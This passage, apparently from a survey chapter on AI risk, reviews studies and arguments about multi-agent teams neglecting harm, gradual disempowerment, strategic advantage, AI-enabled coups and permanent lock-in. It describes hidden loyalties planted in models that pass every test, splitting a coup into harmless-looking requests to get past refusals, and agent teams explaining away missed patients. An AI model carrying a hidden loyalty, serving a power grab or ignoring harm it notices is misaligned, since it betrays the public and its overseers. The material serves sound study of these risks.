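Agents can also cause harm when they all share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and saving money.

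A single agent usually chose to save more lives than a team did. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and each programmer wrote one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 and 5 points for the other two models.

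Srinivasan and colleagues traced most of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else (the term is unrelated to the diffusion of AI). Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. If they noticed that it missed sick patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or call it another agent's job. Averaged over all the models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This evidence is statistical and relies on another AI's classification of the agents' behaviour, but it fits what happened when the researchers changed the teams.

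Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This brought every model's teams back to about the level of a single agent.

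The results were less clear for a second program, which recommended news articles and had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview's gap there was only 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The same combination of remedies worked best, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. A developer couldn't have predicted how a model's teams would do on one task by testing the model alone or by testing its teams on the other task.

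The programmers' mistake was a form of obedience, since each wrote only the part the manager assigned. Developers have good reasons to train agents this way, because an agent that rewrites whatever it disapproves of is dangerous too. But if every AI in an economy does only the job its owner assigned, perhaps none will be assigned to notice that people are losing control.

### From nine agents to a society

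These experiments support one premise of gradual disempowerment, that individually well-behaved agents can produce bad results together. They don't test its central claim, that institutions neglect people they no longer need. The simulated users never became less useful to anybody, and no agent grew richer from one run to the next. Both experiments were also designed to create conflicts that nobody could fully resolve, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence of how often agents will fail in ordinary use.

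Societies have ways of settling competing claims that these teams mostly lacked. If the sixteen researchers had bought computing time at a market price, the most urgent jobs might have run first even without a coordinator. Food inspectors and financial regulators do much the same job as the safety lead in the sepsis test. Societies also have years to notice problems and change the rules, while the agents had one attempt.

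But in both studies, the researchers who applied the remedies had complete control over the team. They could appoint a lead, and every agent accepted it. Nobody can appoint a safety lead for the world economy, and a company can escape a national regulator by moving abroad. An AI coordinator for everyone would also hold a great deal of power, which is the danger that wide distribution is supposed to avoid.

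### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. He points out that the feedback in these accounts only makes things worse. In real societies, people who feel threatened also organise, and their resistance can slow a technology or change its direction.

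His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI already ranges from hunger strikes to attempts to sabotage training data. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. Jedlička can imagine a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on AI, and movements of people it has displaced. He also expects outcomes to vary by place. The European Union, for example, may cushion job losses better than the United States.

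He calls the most extreme version of this a "social singularity", in which people's expectations of superintelligence disrupt society enough to redirect AI development before anyone has built a superintelligence. If enough people believed a forecast of gradual disempowerment and acted on it, they could then help prevent that outcome.

This is a fair criticism of any story in which billions of people lose their livelihoods quietly. But Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. The British government sent soldiers and made breaking the machines punishable by death, and the mills kept running. Hollywood's screenwriters did better in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on the use of AI. The studios still needed their scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people will be angriest about AI when fewer employers need their work.

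Resistance in one country may also fail if others don't join. A country that protects human jobs could fall behind its neighbours, and its voters might then decide that the protection isn't worth it. But if a country protected jobs and prospered, people elsewhere could demand the same from their own governments.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence and every realistic way of getting it back. By that definition, people in a society where AI makes most decisions aren't permanently disempowered if voters could still reverse the arrangement. It would be hard to tell from outside when voters had lost that ability, because elections might carry on as before.

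Jedlička concedes that a sudden revolt could interrupt the gradual path after a long time, and warns that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. People who rebel early may find little support because most of their neighbours are still enjoying cheaper goods and better medicine, but by the time everyone is angry, the army may no longer need soldiers who could refuse to fire on rebels.

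## How a lead could put one state or a small group in control

A few people could control the world's future only if a state or company turned its lead in AI into dominance over its rivals, and a handful of people controlled that state or company. Rivals are the main obstacle to dominance, and colleagues, courts and voters are the main obstacle to control by a small group. Either could happen without the other. A democracy could dominate every other country while its citizens still chose the government, and a dictator with an army of robots could rule one country while its neighbours stayed independent.

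### What a decisive strategic advantage requires

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to take complete control of the world. Even the strongest state may not have one. The United States has the largest economy and the most expensive armed forces, but it can't make Russia or China disarm. A few months' lead in AI would change that only if AI research widened the gap faster than rivals could close it, the leader's industry outgrew everyone else's, or a new weapon disarmed its rivals.

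Research could widen the gap if AI greatly speeds it up, because a lead of a few months would then separate much weaker systems from much stronger ones, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Could a company overpower nations?*

Suppose the leader's AI doubles in capability every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons now do, and a rival follows the same path three months behind. The table shows how many times more capable the leader's AI is than the rival's.

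| Months since the leader started | Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Each takes the same time | Each takes 25% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 17 | 74 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The rival stays three months behind. In the accelerating case, a doubling takes six days by month 17, and the formula gives infinite capability at month 18. Real research would hit a limit before then, and the size of the leader's advantage depends on how soon that happens.

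Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) quotes this and advises readers to ignore what AI companies say about risk, since they keep expressing alarm and then releasing stronger models. But METR's assessment of Anthropic also attributed most of the company's faster progress to AI. Neither Amodei's statement nor METR's assessment shows that each improvement speeds up the next, as the accelerating case requires.

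Industrial growth could have a similar effect. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) starts from the fact that countries growing at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, so to pull away, a country has to grow faster than the others for long enough. Suppose a country with a quarter of the world's output starts building robot factories a year before anyone else, and the other economies stay the same size during that year. If its output doubles once in that year, its share rises to 40 percent, and if it doubles six times, to about 96 percent. The country keeps its new share when the others begin growing at the same rate.

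Six doublings in a year would be far faster than any economy has ever grown. The factories would also need ore, energy and machinery, some of it from countries that could see what was happening and stop selling. A company would have to grow even more than a country, since no company today earns as much as 1 percent of world output.

A military breakthrough could matter sooner. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Avi Parrack and Davidson discuss how SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity. It could then put thousands of missile interceptors into orbit and perhaps stop its rivals from reaching space. If the interceptors worked well enough, rivals' nuclear weapons would no longer deter the United States.

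"Well enough" is a very high standard. If a rival launched 300 warheads and the defences stopped 99 percent of them, three would still get through on average. To have a 95 percent chance of stopping them all, the defences would need to be about 99.98 percent reliable against each one. Rivals could also fight back with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites, and might do so before the system was finished. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

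### Attack, defence and the lag between them

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. Their AIs seek power for themselves, but the same reasoning applies to obedient AIs whose owners order an attack. Let A be the time the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence. Let D be the time the rival needs to prepare its defence, and L the time by which the rival is behind. The leader wins if

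A < L + D

The model assumes that both sides take equally long to develop AI that can attack or defend, so the speed of that development doesn't affect the result. The leader has an advantage even if attack and defence are equally quick, because the rival starts later.

| Lag (L) | Attack (A) | Defence (D) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6 days | 3 days | One power |
| 15 days | 30 days | 3 days | Several powers |
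| 6 days | 10 days | 5 days | One power |
| 60 days | 180 days | 90 days | Several powers |

The first two cases use average times from an example in the paper. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add some uncertainty around those averages, the chance of a single power is close to 100 percent in the first case and about 0.3 percent in the second. The last case has the same lag as the first, but the attack takes long enough for the rival to prepare.

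They provisionally expect attacks to be quicker than both defences and lags, partly because of how computer security works. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one at random. The chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found is only 1 percent. If the defender has the resources to find and fix 95 flaws, that chance rises to 95 percent. Defence therefore does better as both sides invest more, and superintelligent AI would make searching for flaws much cheaper.

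Like the owners in Herd's argument, a leader that could win might still prefer peace, depending on how much it values victory. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than peace, any chance of winning makes an attack worthwhile. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect attacks unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of valuable trade.

They also find that an AI is less likely to attack if it doesn't know whether it is in the lead, because a stronger rival may be about to strike, which makes defense more urgent. Having more rivals also discourages attack. If a leader has an independent 90 percent chance of defeating each rival, it has a 59 percent chance of defeating five rivals and a 35 percent chance of defeating ten.

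### Why several powers might remain

Diminishing returns could prevent the leader from pulling away. For years, AI improved at a fairly steady rate while the number of researchers, the supply of chips and spending all grew quickly. That suggests each improvement took more effort than the one before. This would put the leader in the last column of the first table, where its advantage shrinks. The acceleration of 2026 is some evidence against this, but it is recent and may have come partly from a one-off improvement in training methods.

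Training models and building hardware also take time. If training a new model takes three months and the closest rival is two months behind, the rival will match the leader's current model before the leader finishes the next one. AI can design a better chip overnight, but someone still has to manufacture it and connect a data centre to a power supply. The leader could avoid some of these delays by improving the software around its model, or by finding a way for the model to keep learning without a new training run.

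Even a much more intelligent AI needs to turn its intelligence into power before the others catch up. Winning elections or buying up an industry would probably take years. Sabotaging rivals' training runs would be quicker, but their security engineers would have help from AI that was only slightly weaker. A leader could also slowly accumulate more resources than everyone else, but the others would have plenty of time to notice.

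If rivals notice a leader pulling ahead, they can form a coalition. Napoleon defeated most of Europe's great powers individually, but he eventually lost to several fighting together. If strength adds up, two rivals together can match a leader 1.8 times as capable as each of them, but matching the leader in the extreme case would take 74. For some tasks, strength doesn't add up at all. For example, a hundred average chess players voting on each move would still lose to a grandmaster. A coalition therefore has to form while the gap is small, when the danger is also less obvious.

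The present gap between companies seems too small for one to dominate unless the feedback becomes much stronger than anything measured so far. A state has more ways to increase its lead. It can merge its companies' computing power, as the President does in *AI 2027*, and keep advanced chips from its rivals. But security strong enough to stop an unaligned AI from hacking its way to power would also stop a well-meaning leader from shutting down reckless projects abroad.

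### Why rulers have needed other people

A dominant state might still have elections, independent courts and an army that refuses unlawful orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that these checks have been hard to remove partly because institutions have depended on people's cooperation. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

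The need for help also makes secrets hard to keep. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that the plot stays secret is about 1 in 23,000. With ten people, that chance is 90 percent.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely to attempt a coup. They focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills most useful for seizing power, such as strategy, hacking and weapons development, and identify three ways it could help with a coup.

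### Replacing accomplices with AI

The first is to replace people with AI that is loyal to one leader. Suppose a country replaces the soldiers guarding its capital with robots that put the president's orders above everyone else's. If the president illegally orders them to arrest the legislature, they do it, and no human has to carry out the order. The robots are working as designed and may be perfectly intent-aligned.

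Armed forces will presumably be cautious about deploying military robots, but fear of falling behind another country could lead them to do so before anyone has settled whose orders the robots should refuse. Someone plotting a coup may not need many of them. In past coups, a few battalions have sometimes been enough because they persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene. A leader could also take over gradually, without soldiers in the streets, by starting with the civil service and using loyal AI to watch opponents, censor the news and produce propaganda.

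After a coup, AI workers could keep the economy running through a general strike. The new ruler could also use AI to replace the people who had supported the coup, including the generals, whom dictators now have to keep happy for as long as they rule.

The second way is to give AI a hidden loyalty, so that it seems to behave normally while serving whoever tampered with its training. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass every security test and then carry out a coup once in service.

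A hidden loyalty could be very hard to find by testing. If the AI changes its behaviour only when it receives a password of twenty random letters, testers face about 2 × 10^28 possible passwords, far too many to try. Inspectors might instead find the loyalty by examining the training data or the AI's internal activity. But if the company that built the AI also has the best tools for inspecting it, outsiders may have to trust the people they are investigating.

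The head of an AI company is in the best position to build a secret loyalty into AI models, particularly if AI has already replaced most of the staff. The chief executive could tell a loyal AI workforce to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on to their successors. The army or the tax office might later buy one of those models without any other human knowing about the loyalty. A foreign government or a corrupt official could also try to insert a secret loyalty, but they would first need access to the training.

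The third way is for a small group to keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, which doesn't require changing the AI. The AI might find a loophole in the constitution, work out which officers are likely to stay neutral, or write a different argument to win over each member of a legislature. The group could build up power this way for years before doing anything that looked like a coup. Exclusive access also makes the other two methods easier, because the AI can help hide a loyalty or advise a president on where to deploy loyal robots first.

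Cotra describes how a company could end up in this position without meaning to. If its AI is far better than anyone else's, the police and the army may have to rely on it, because nothing else can protect them from AI that powerful. If the AI is really loyal to the company, the government is full of double agents. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military. She thinks this is plausible if progress is fast enough.

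In a post introducing their work, Davidson and colleagues suggest that somebody who wanted to take over the world might do best to start with a coup in whichever country leads in AI. A successful coup would give them the country's chips, armed forces and lead over its rivals, and they would no longer need voters to support a war.

### Concentration without a coup

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from a career advice organisation, argues that a group that seized one institution might still be far from controlling everything. It describes two other processes that could help such a group gain wider control. A few people could become so rich that governments depended on them, and most people could lose the ability to understand what was happening well enough to organise against it.

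The profile includes a fictional scenario in which both occur. In 2029, a company called Apex AI automates AI research. Fearing China, the American government puts all the country's AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex gets three of its nine seats. By 2032, AI companies provide most of the federal government's tax revenue. Apex wants to merge with a rival, which would give the combined company 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. The president wants to block the merger, but the council's economic models predict that doing so would be disastrous. Those models run on Apex's AI, which subtly favours Apex. Citizens' own AI advisers also tell them the merger is good for the country, because Apex and its rival made the advisers.

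By 2035 the executives could seize control openly, but they don't need to, because their AI drafts most of the council's proposals, evaluates the alternatives and selects the information the other members see. This resembles gradual disempowerment, except that it benefits particular people, some of whom may know it.

In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile, argued that more gradual routes deserve attention alongside deliberate seizures of power. In her example, as reported by 80,000 Hours, elections might continue, but whoever offered voters the most generous handouts would win. People would go along with this because they were getting rich, while a small group decided foreign policy and what the country invested in, and it would be hard to say exactly when democracy had ended.

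The profile also lists developments that could keep power spread out. AI's rapid self-improvement might stall, letting the followers catch up. Running models for longer might become more important than expensive training, allowing more companies to compete. Cheap, capable AI could help ordinary people understand what their government is doing and make direct democracy more practical. How much it helped would depend on whether they could get an AI adviser that the government or a dominant company hadn't tampered with.

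### One estimate of the risk

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The committee that controls Safer-4 in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* would be that small, with between ten and twenty members.

The 23 percent estimate applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance of both conditions being met would put the overall risk from these routes at about 11.5 percent. The estimate does not cover what happens if alignment fails.

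More than half of the 23 percent comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. In an autocracy, a few people are already in charge, so the main remaining obstacle is dominating other countries. In a democracy, a president has legal authority and armed forces, while a company has the best AI. Each normally checks the other, and an alliance would remove both checks.

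Company leaders account for only about 8 percentage points. A company would have to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful. Officials can inspect its offices, cancel its contracts, take over its data centres or arrest its executives. In a comment on Cotra's post, Linch similarly thinks it much more likely that the government will partly or fully nationalise the AI companies and that the executive branch will then have a lot of control over what their AI values.

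These are one person's gut estimates, some of a whole route and others of smaller questions that nonplus fed into a simple model. The model can make the guesses consistent with one another but not more accurate, and nonplus gives wide ranges. Small differences in the guesses can change the result a great deal. If a plot faced four obstacles and had a 70 percent chance of overcoming each, it would succeed 24 percent of the time. With a 60 percent chance for each, it would succeed 13 percent of the time, and with 80 percent, 41 percent of the time. The ranking of the routes is probably more informative than the total, because it rests on a plausible argument about who can stop whom.

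The assumption that alignment has been solved also separates takeovers by people from takeovers by AIs, which might be hard to tell apart in practice. According to *New 80k problem profile*, some critics expect most takeovers to involve both people and AIs seeking power, making it unclear at the time which was in charge. A president might believe that an AI was helping to secure the presidency when it was really securing its own position.

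### What stands in a plotter's way

Mature democracies almost never have coups, as 80,000 Hours points out, and they rarely decline all the way into dictatorship. But that record comes from a time when plotters needed many people's help. It is good evidence about the next few years, while soldiers and officials are still human, but weaker evidence about a government that has replaced most of them with AI.

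Nearly everyone also has a reason to resist a takeover, including most of today's powerful people, who would lose their positions. A general who wanted to overthrow the government would have to worry about the other armed services, the police and the intelligence agencies. But if they all run on AI from one company, and that AI is secretly loyal to the general, they can't act independently and the general can defeat all of them in the same way.

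Courts can declare a decree illegal, but they depend on other people to enforce the ruling, and they are slow. If AI made events move ten times as fast, a six-month court case would span what is now five years' worth of events. Elections are slow too, and a president could do many irreversible things between them.

Staff can refuse to take part or tell the press, as the whistleblower does in *AI 2027*. They have the most influence early on, while companies still need engineers to train AI and armies still need soldiers. But each stage of automation looks harmless. Few engineers would resign because their company had automated its testing department, even though the testers might have been the ones to notice a hidden loyalty in the AI.

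Other states would remain an obstacle even after a successful coup. Foreign governments often recognise whoever wins one, but they would have a stronger reason to resist a ruler who might soon be able to dominate them too. They could withhold trade, shelter the previous government or threaten retaliation. These measures would work only if the lead were small enough to leave them some leverage.

AI could refuse to help with a coup. Cotra wants developers to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing that training. Robots trained this way would not arrest the legislature, so a plotter would need human accomplices again. But a ruler who controlled the legislature could change the law first. A plotter could also divide a coup into harmless-looking tasks, asking one copy for a list of officers' home addresses, another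 for a timetable of troop movements and a third for a speech about a national emergency.

Robots running copies of the same AI model are also likely to make the same decision about an unlawful order, whereas human soldiers will argue about it and some will disobey even if most don't. A plotter who finds one argument that persuades the model to obey can therefore use it on every robot in the army.

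## Is control by a few worse than wide distribution?

Restricting superintelligence to a few holders makes it easier for them to take over, while distributing it widely gives more people the means to attack everyone else. Many people who want to restrict superintelligence are happy for today's AI to spread, but worry about future AI that can invent new weapons or build still more capable AI.

### Why somebody might have to limit access

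The first argument for restricting access is that AI might make some extremely destructive weapon cheap to build. One example is mirror life, bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Biologists fear that immune systems would barely recognise such bacteria, which could then infect people, animals and plants. Nobody can make them yet. If a small laboratory could make them by following a superintelligence's instructions, anyone who owned an obedient superintelligence could kill billions of people.

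Advocates of restriction doubt that people could live safely with widely distributed superintelligence. Defences would have to work against every weapon that a superintelligence could design, and attackers can sometimes overwhelm a defence that works. Releasing two engineered viruses costs perhaps twice as much as releasing one, but a country prepared for one epidemic may not cope with both. Deterrence has worked among nine nuclear states, which all have a lot to lose. It wouldn't stop a terrorist group that wanted to die, and among thousands of owners somebody would eventually miscalculate. Governments could control the ingredients instead, as they do with uranium, but a biological weapon might need only ordinary laboratory supplies. They would then have to inspect every laboratory on Earth, which would give the inspectors about as much power as inspecting every data centre would.

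If none of these methods is enough, somebody has to keep the most capable AI away from most people. Others will try to train their own, so whoever sets the limit also needs the power to enforce it. Shutting down a secret project in a hostile country might take spies, sanctions or bombs, and probably better AI than the project has. On this view, some concentration of power is unavoidable. The United States and China are the most likely to hold that power, and both would want to keep such weapons from everybody else. Other people could still use AI for most purposes. For example, a hospital could have a superhuman system for designing drugs, as long as it refused to design pathogens.

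Enforcement also gets harder every year because training costs keep falling. Inspectors who could once watch a few dozen data centres would eventually have to watch thousands of organisations. That is a reason to start early, but it also means the enforcers will need more and more power, unless they use their lead to stop all rivals for good. An agency able to search any computer on Earth for weapon designs could also use that power to identify dissidents.

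The argument depends on there being at least one weapon that is easy to make and that nobody can defend against. The evidence on offence and defence makes this plausible, but nobody knows whether there will be one. If the worst weapon took a hundred specialists several years to build, ordinary policing might be enough.

### What restriction does to the people in charge

People with similar amounts of power depend on one another. A shopkeeper who cheats customers loses them, and a minister who lies to parliament may have to resign. Opponents of centralised AI think these pressures are a large part of why people behave decently, and a ruler who needs nobody's cooperation would escape them. Few people would trust an AI with the whole world just because it had behaved well while they could still switch it off. The same caution seems reasonable with a human being, since we have mostly seen how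 people behave when others can stop them. A project about to gain enormous power would also attract people who want power, so it might not stay in its founders' hands.

Some opponents of control by a few object even to a kind ruler. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. A slave with a gentle master isn't free in this sense, because the master could become cruel and the slave could do nothing about it. Everyone outside a ruling committee would be in a similar position, however well the committee treated them.

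The writer Ramez Naam contrasts a "singleton" world, where safety depends on one superintelligence built by trustworthy people, with a "plural" world, where it depends on billions of people having AI and checking one another. He writes that plural societies have lasted and have done the most for people's welfare and freedom, while some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from too few people having too much power. He thinks anyone who says AI is different must provide extremely strong evidence. A reader replied that diversity isn't always good and asked him to imagine "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons".

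The reader's example exposes a gap in Naam's argument, because the societies he admires are politically pluralist but don't let citizens own nuclear weapons. Their history supports letting many people decide how to use dangerous technology, but it doesn't show that each person should have their own supply. Naam's demand for strong evidence is also hard to meet in time, because the clearest evidence that AI makes mass killing easy would come only after many people had died.

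Someone also has to decide who gets access, and at present a few companies make most of those decisions. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, criticised an Anthropic policy under which its AI could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after complaints. Konwinski objects less to the policy itself than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make the decision. He argues that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he accepts that the leaders of these companies are thoughtful people.

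Konwinski takes the dangers of AI seriously and sees safety as a matter of correcting errors. Medicine and aviation became safer because many people could look for mistakes and challenge accepted ideas, and he wants outside researchers to be able to do the same with frontier AI. This is a good reason to let outsiders study the most capable models, but a weaker reason to publish the weights, because people can learn from a disaster only if enough of them survive to investigate it.

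Government control can be equally hard to challenge. In June 2026, an American export-control order restricted access to two Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5, based on users' nationality. The Next Web reports that Anthropic couldn't apply this rule across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the Trump administration had a framework for reviewing new models by October but still hadn't published it. Outsiders weren't sure which models it covered. Companies can hardly appeal against a rule they haven't seen, and voters can't judge it.

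### Would secure rulers be cruel?

*Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (Davidson, 2025) considers what a takeover would reveal about whoever carried it out. An AI that took over would have escaped its makers' attempts to align it, so its values might be alien to us. A person who took over would be more likely than most people to be callous, vengeful or sadistic. If one person in a hundred enjoyed other people's suffering, and such people were twenty times as likely as anyone else to seize power when they could, about 17 percent of those who seized power would be sadists.

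He also compares where AIs and humans get their values. Today's AI models learn many of their good traits from human writing and their training, whereas evolution and society have often rewarded people for selfishness. But developers may increasingly train AI in automated environments that reward getting things done, which could weaken those good traits. AI might also be more competent than a human ruler, though a good AI adviser could largely make up the difference.

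Davidson's reasoning applies most strongly to people who seize power by force or deceit. An elected government that gained control of superintelligence lawfully wouldn't have been selected in the same way, although election campaigns favour ambitious people too. But it would create a position that the worst people would want to take over.

Seth Herd, who had earlier argued that widely shared AI would lead to disaster, argued in 2026 that completely secure power would make most people better. He thinks past rulers caused suffering mostly for practical reasons. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised people in the Congo because he wanted rubber. Other rulers feared that rivals would kill them, or believed subordinates who lied. For example, a party chief in the Soviet region of Ryazan promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production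 in later years.

A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would not need anyone's labour, would have no rivals to fear, and could get an honest answer to any question. If the economy grew a thousandfold, a tenth of 1 percent of its output would equal everything the world produces today, so even a selfish ruler with slight goodwill could make everyone rich with that share. Herd expects such a ruler to hear criticism, ask the AI whether the critics have a point, and improve over decades or centuries.

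He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under a single ruler at 90 to 99 percent. The main danger he sees is a truly cruel person gaining control and never changing. He thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, because the others could outweigh its worst member. He would still prefer a slowdown or a pause, and he calls his estimates very uncertain.

Herd developed the argument in a debate with a co-author who expects rule by one or a few people to turn out terribly. The co-author thinks most rulers would never ask their AI to help them become better people. He thinks Herd assumes that a ruler has a small, constant chance of asking each day, and so is bound to ask eventually. If the chance is 1 percent a year, the ruler has a 95 percent chance of asking within 300 years. But someone who gets used to being obeyed may become less interested in improving. If the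 chance starts at 1 percent and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the ruler has only about an 18 percent chance of ever asking.

Abundance doesn't settle the matter either, because it makes control as easy as generosity. A ruler who wants everyone to practise one religion could give them all palaces and still punish those who don't pray. Herd replies that a basically good person wouldn't want to control what people think, but plenty of people who loved their families and gave to charity have supported religious persecution.

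Herd also expects rulers to get the truth, because a capable AI would flatter them only if they asked it to. But many powerful people have more or less asked their human advisers for flattery. Herd says nobody has ever held perfectly secure power. If he is right, the record of past tyrants is weak evidence against his view, but he has no examples to support it.

### The odds over a century

If a world with widely distributed superintelligence has a constant 1 percent chance of catastrophe every year, it has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century (0.99^100). With a hundred independent owners, keeping the total risk even that low requires each owner to have only about a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year.

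Defenders of wide distribution therefore need the risk to fall over time. If the risk in year t is p(t), the chance of surviving T years is

S(T) = (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(T))

The table starts with a 1 percent risk in the first year.

| How the yearly risk changes | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 37% | 0.004% |
| Shrinks by a hundredth every year | 53% | 37% |
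| Shrinks by a twentieth every year | 82% | 82% |

If the risk declines at the fastest rate, nearly all the danger comes in the first century, and a world that survives that century will probably last. The risk might fall like this if people improved their defences faster than others invented new weapons. It could also rise, since training costs keep falling and more people would gain access to powerful AI.

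Restriction would replace much of this risk with the risk of bad rulers. Suppose it removed the danger of attack entirely, and that living under bad rulers forever would be as bad as a catastrophe. Over a century, restriction would then be better if the chance of getting acceptable rulers were above 37 percent, assuming the risk in the distributed world stayed constant. If that risk shrank by a twentieth every year, the chance would have to be above 82 percent. Herd's estimate of 90 to 99 percent would favor restriction in both cases, but an estimate of 50 percent would favor it only if the risk stayed constant.

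The result also depends on how bad the bad rulers are. If a good future counts as 1, extinction as 0 and life under bad rulers as 0.5, restriction with even odds of good or bad rulers is worth 0.75, which is better than a distributed world with a 53 percent chance of survival. If bad rulers would make people wish they had never been born, their rule could count as −1, and restriction with the same odds would be worth 0. Davidson's argument is a reason to take very bad rulers seriously. Restriction would also leave other dangers, since the holders' AI could turn out to be misaligned or two holders could go to war.

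Replacing rulers regularly doesn't help unless people can remove the bad ones. Suppose each new ruler has a 10 percent chance of being a tyrant. If a tyrant can abolish the succession, the chance of getting through ten rulers without permanent tyranny is about 35 percent, slightly worse than the chance of getting through a century in the distributed world with constant risk. If every ruler has to leave after four years, people would spend about a tenth of their time under tyrants, but no tyrant would stay longer than that. To enforce the limit, people outside the government need enough power to remove a ruler who refuses to go, and restricting AI to a few people could take that power away.

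### How AI could make a regime permanent

Dictatorships have always ended eventually, because the dictator dies, the successors change course, the army mutinies or a foreign power invades. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could change this through lock-in, in which a state of affairs becomes so entrenched that nobody can change it for a very long time. They think AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals almost perfectly, and to build institutions that pursue those goals for millions or even trillions of years.

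Preserving the goals is the easy part, because computers can correct copying errors. Suppose an institution keeps its goals on five computers, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of developing an error in a particular place. If the computers compare copies every year and restore whatever most of them agree on, an error survives only if at least three copies go wrong in that place in the same year, which has a chance of about 1 in 100 million. With eleven copies, at least six would have to go wrong, and the chance falls to about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

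Even when a text is perfectly preserved, its interpretation can change. Judges disagree about how an eighteenth-century constitution applies to the internet, and each generation reads it differently. An institution run by AI could store the text along with an AI that understood what the founders wanted, then start up an unchanged copy of that AI thousands of years later to rule on a question the founders never considered.

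The institution then needs a workforce that keeps carrying out those rulings.

| What has ended past regimes | How AI could prevent it |
|---|---|
| The ruler dies | AI keeps pursuing the ruler's goals, or helps doctors keep the ruler alive |
| Successors want something else | Unchanged copies of the original AI check every new system before it gains any power |
| Officials or soldiers rebel | Loyal machines do their jobs |
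| A rival defeats the regime | The regime prevents any rival from becoming strong enough |

Preventing rivals is the hardest of these, because it requires dominance over the whole world or an agreement among nearly all the major powers. A regime that ruled only one country could still lose a war. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe what rulers could do, but rulers might not want to do it. Herd doubts that they would, because committing to a plan forever means giving up the freedom to change their minds.

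A single secure ruler might see no reason to do it, but committee members who distrust one another could have a strong reason. Each might accept less power in return for a guarantee that nobody could later change the agreement.

People could also use lock-in to guarantee everyone an income and the right to vote, so that no later ruler could take them away. But they could also preserve their mistakes. If the most powerful governments of 1700 had been able to lock in their values, slavery might still be legal everywhere. A distributed world might need some permanent rules too, because lasting a million years would require an average risk of catastrophe well below one in a million a year.

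### Mistakes that nobody can undo

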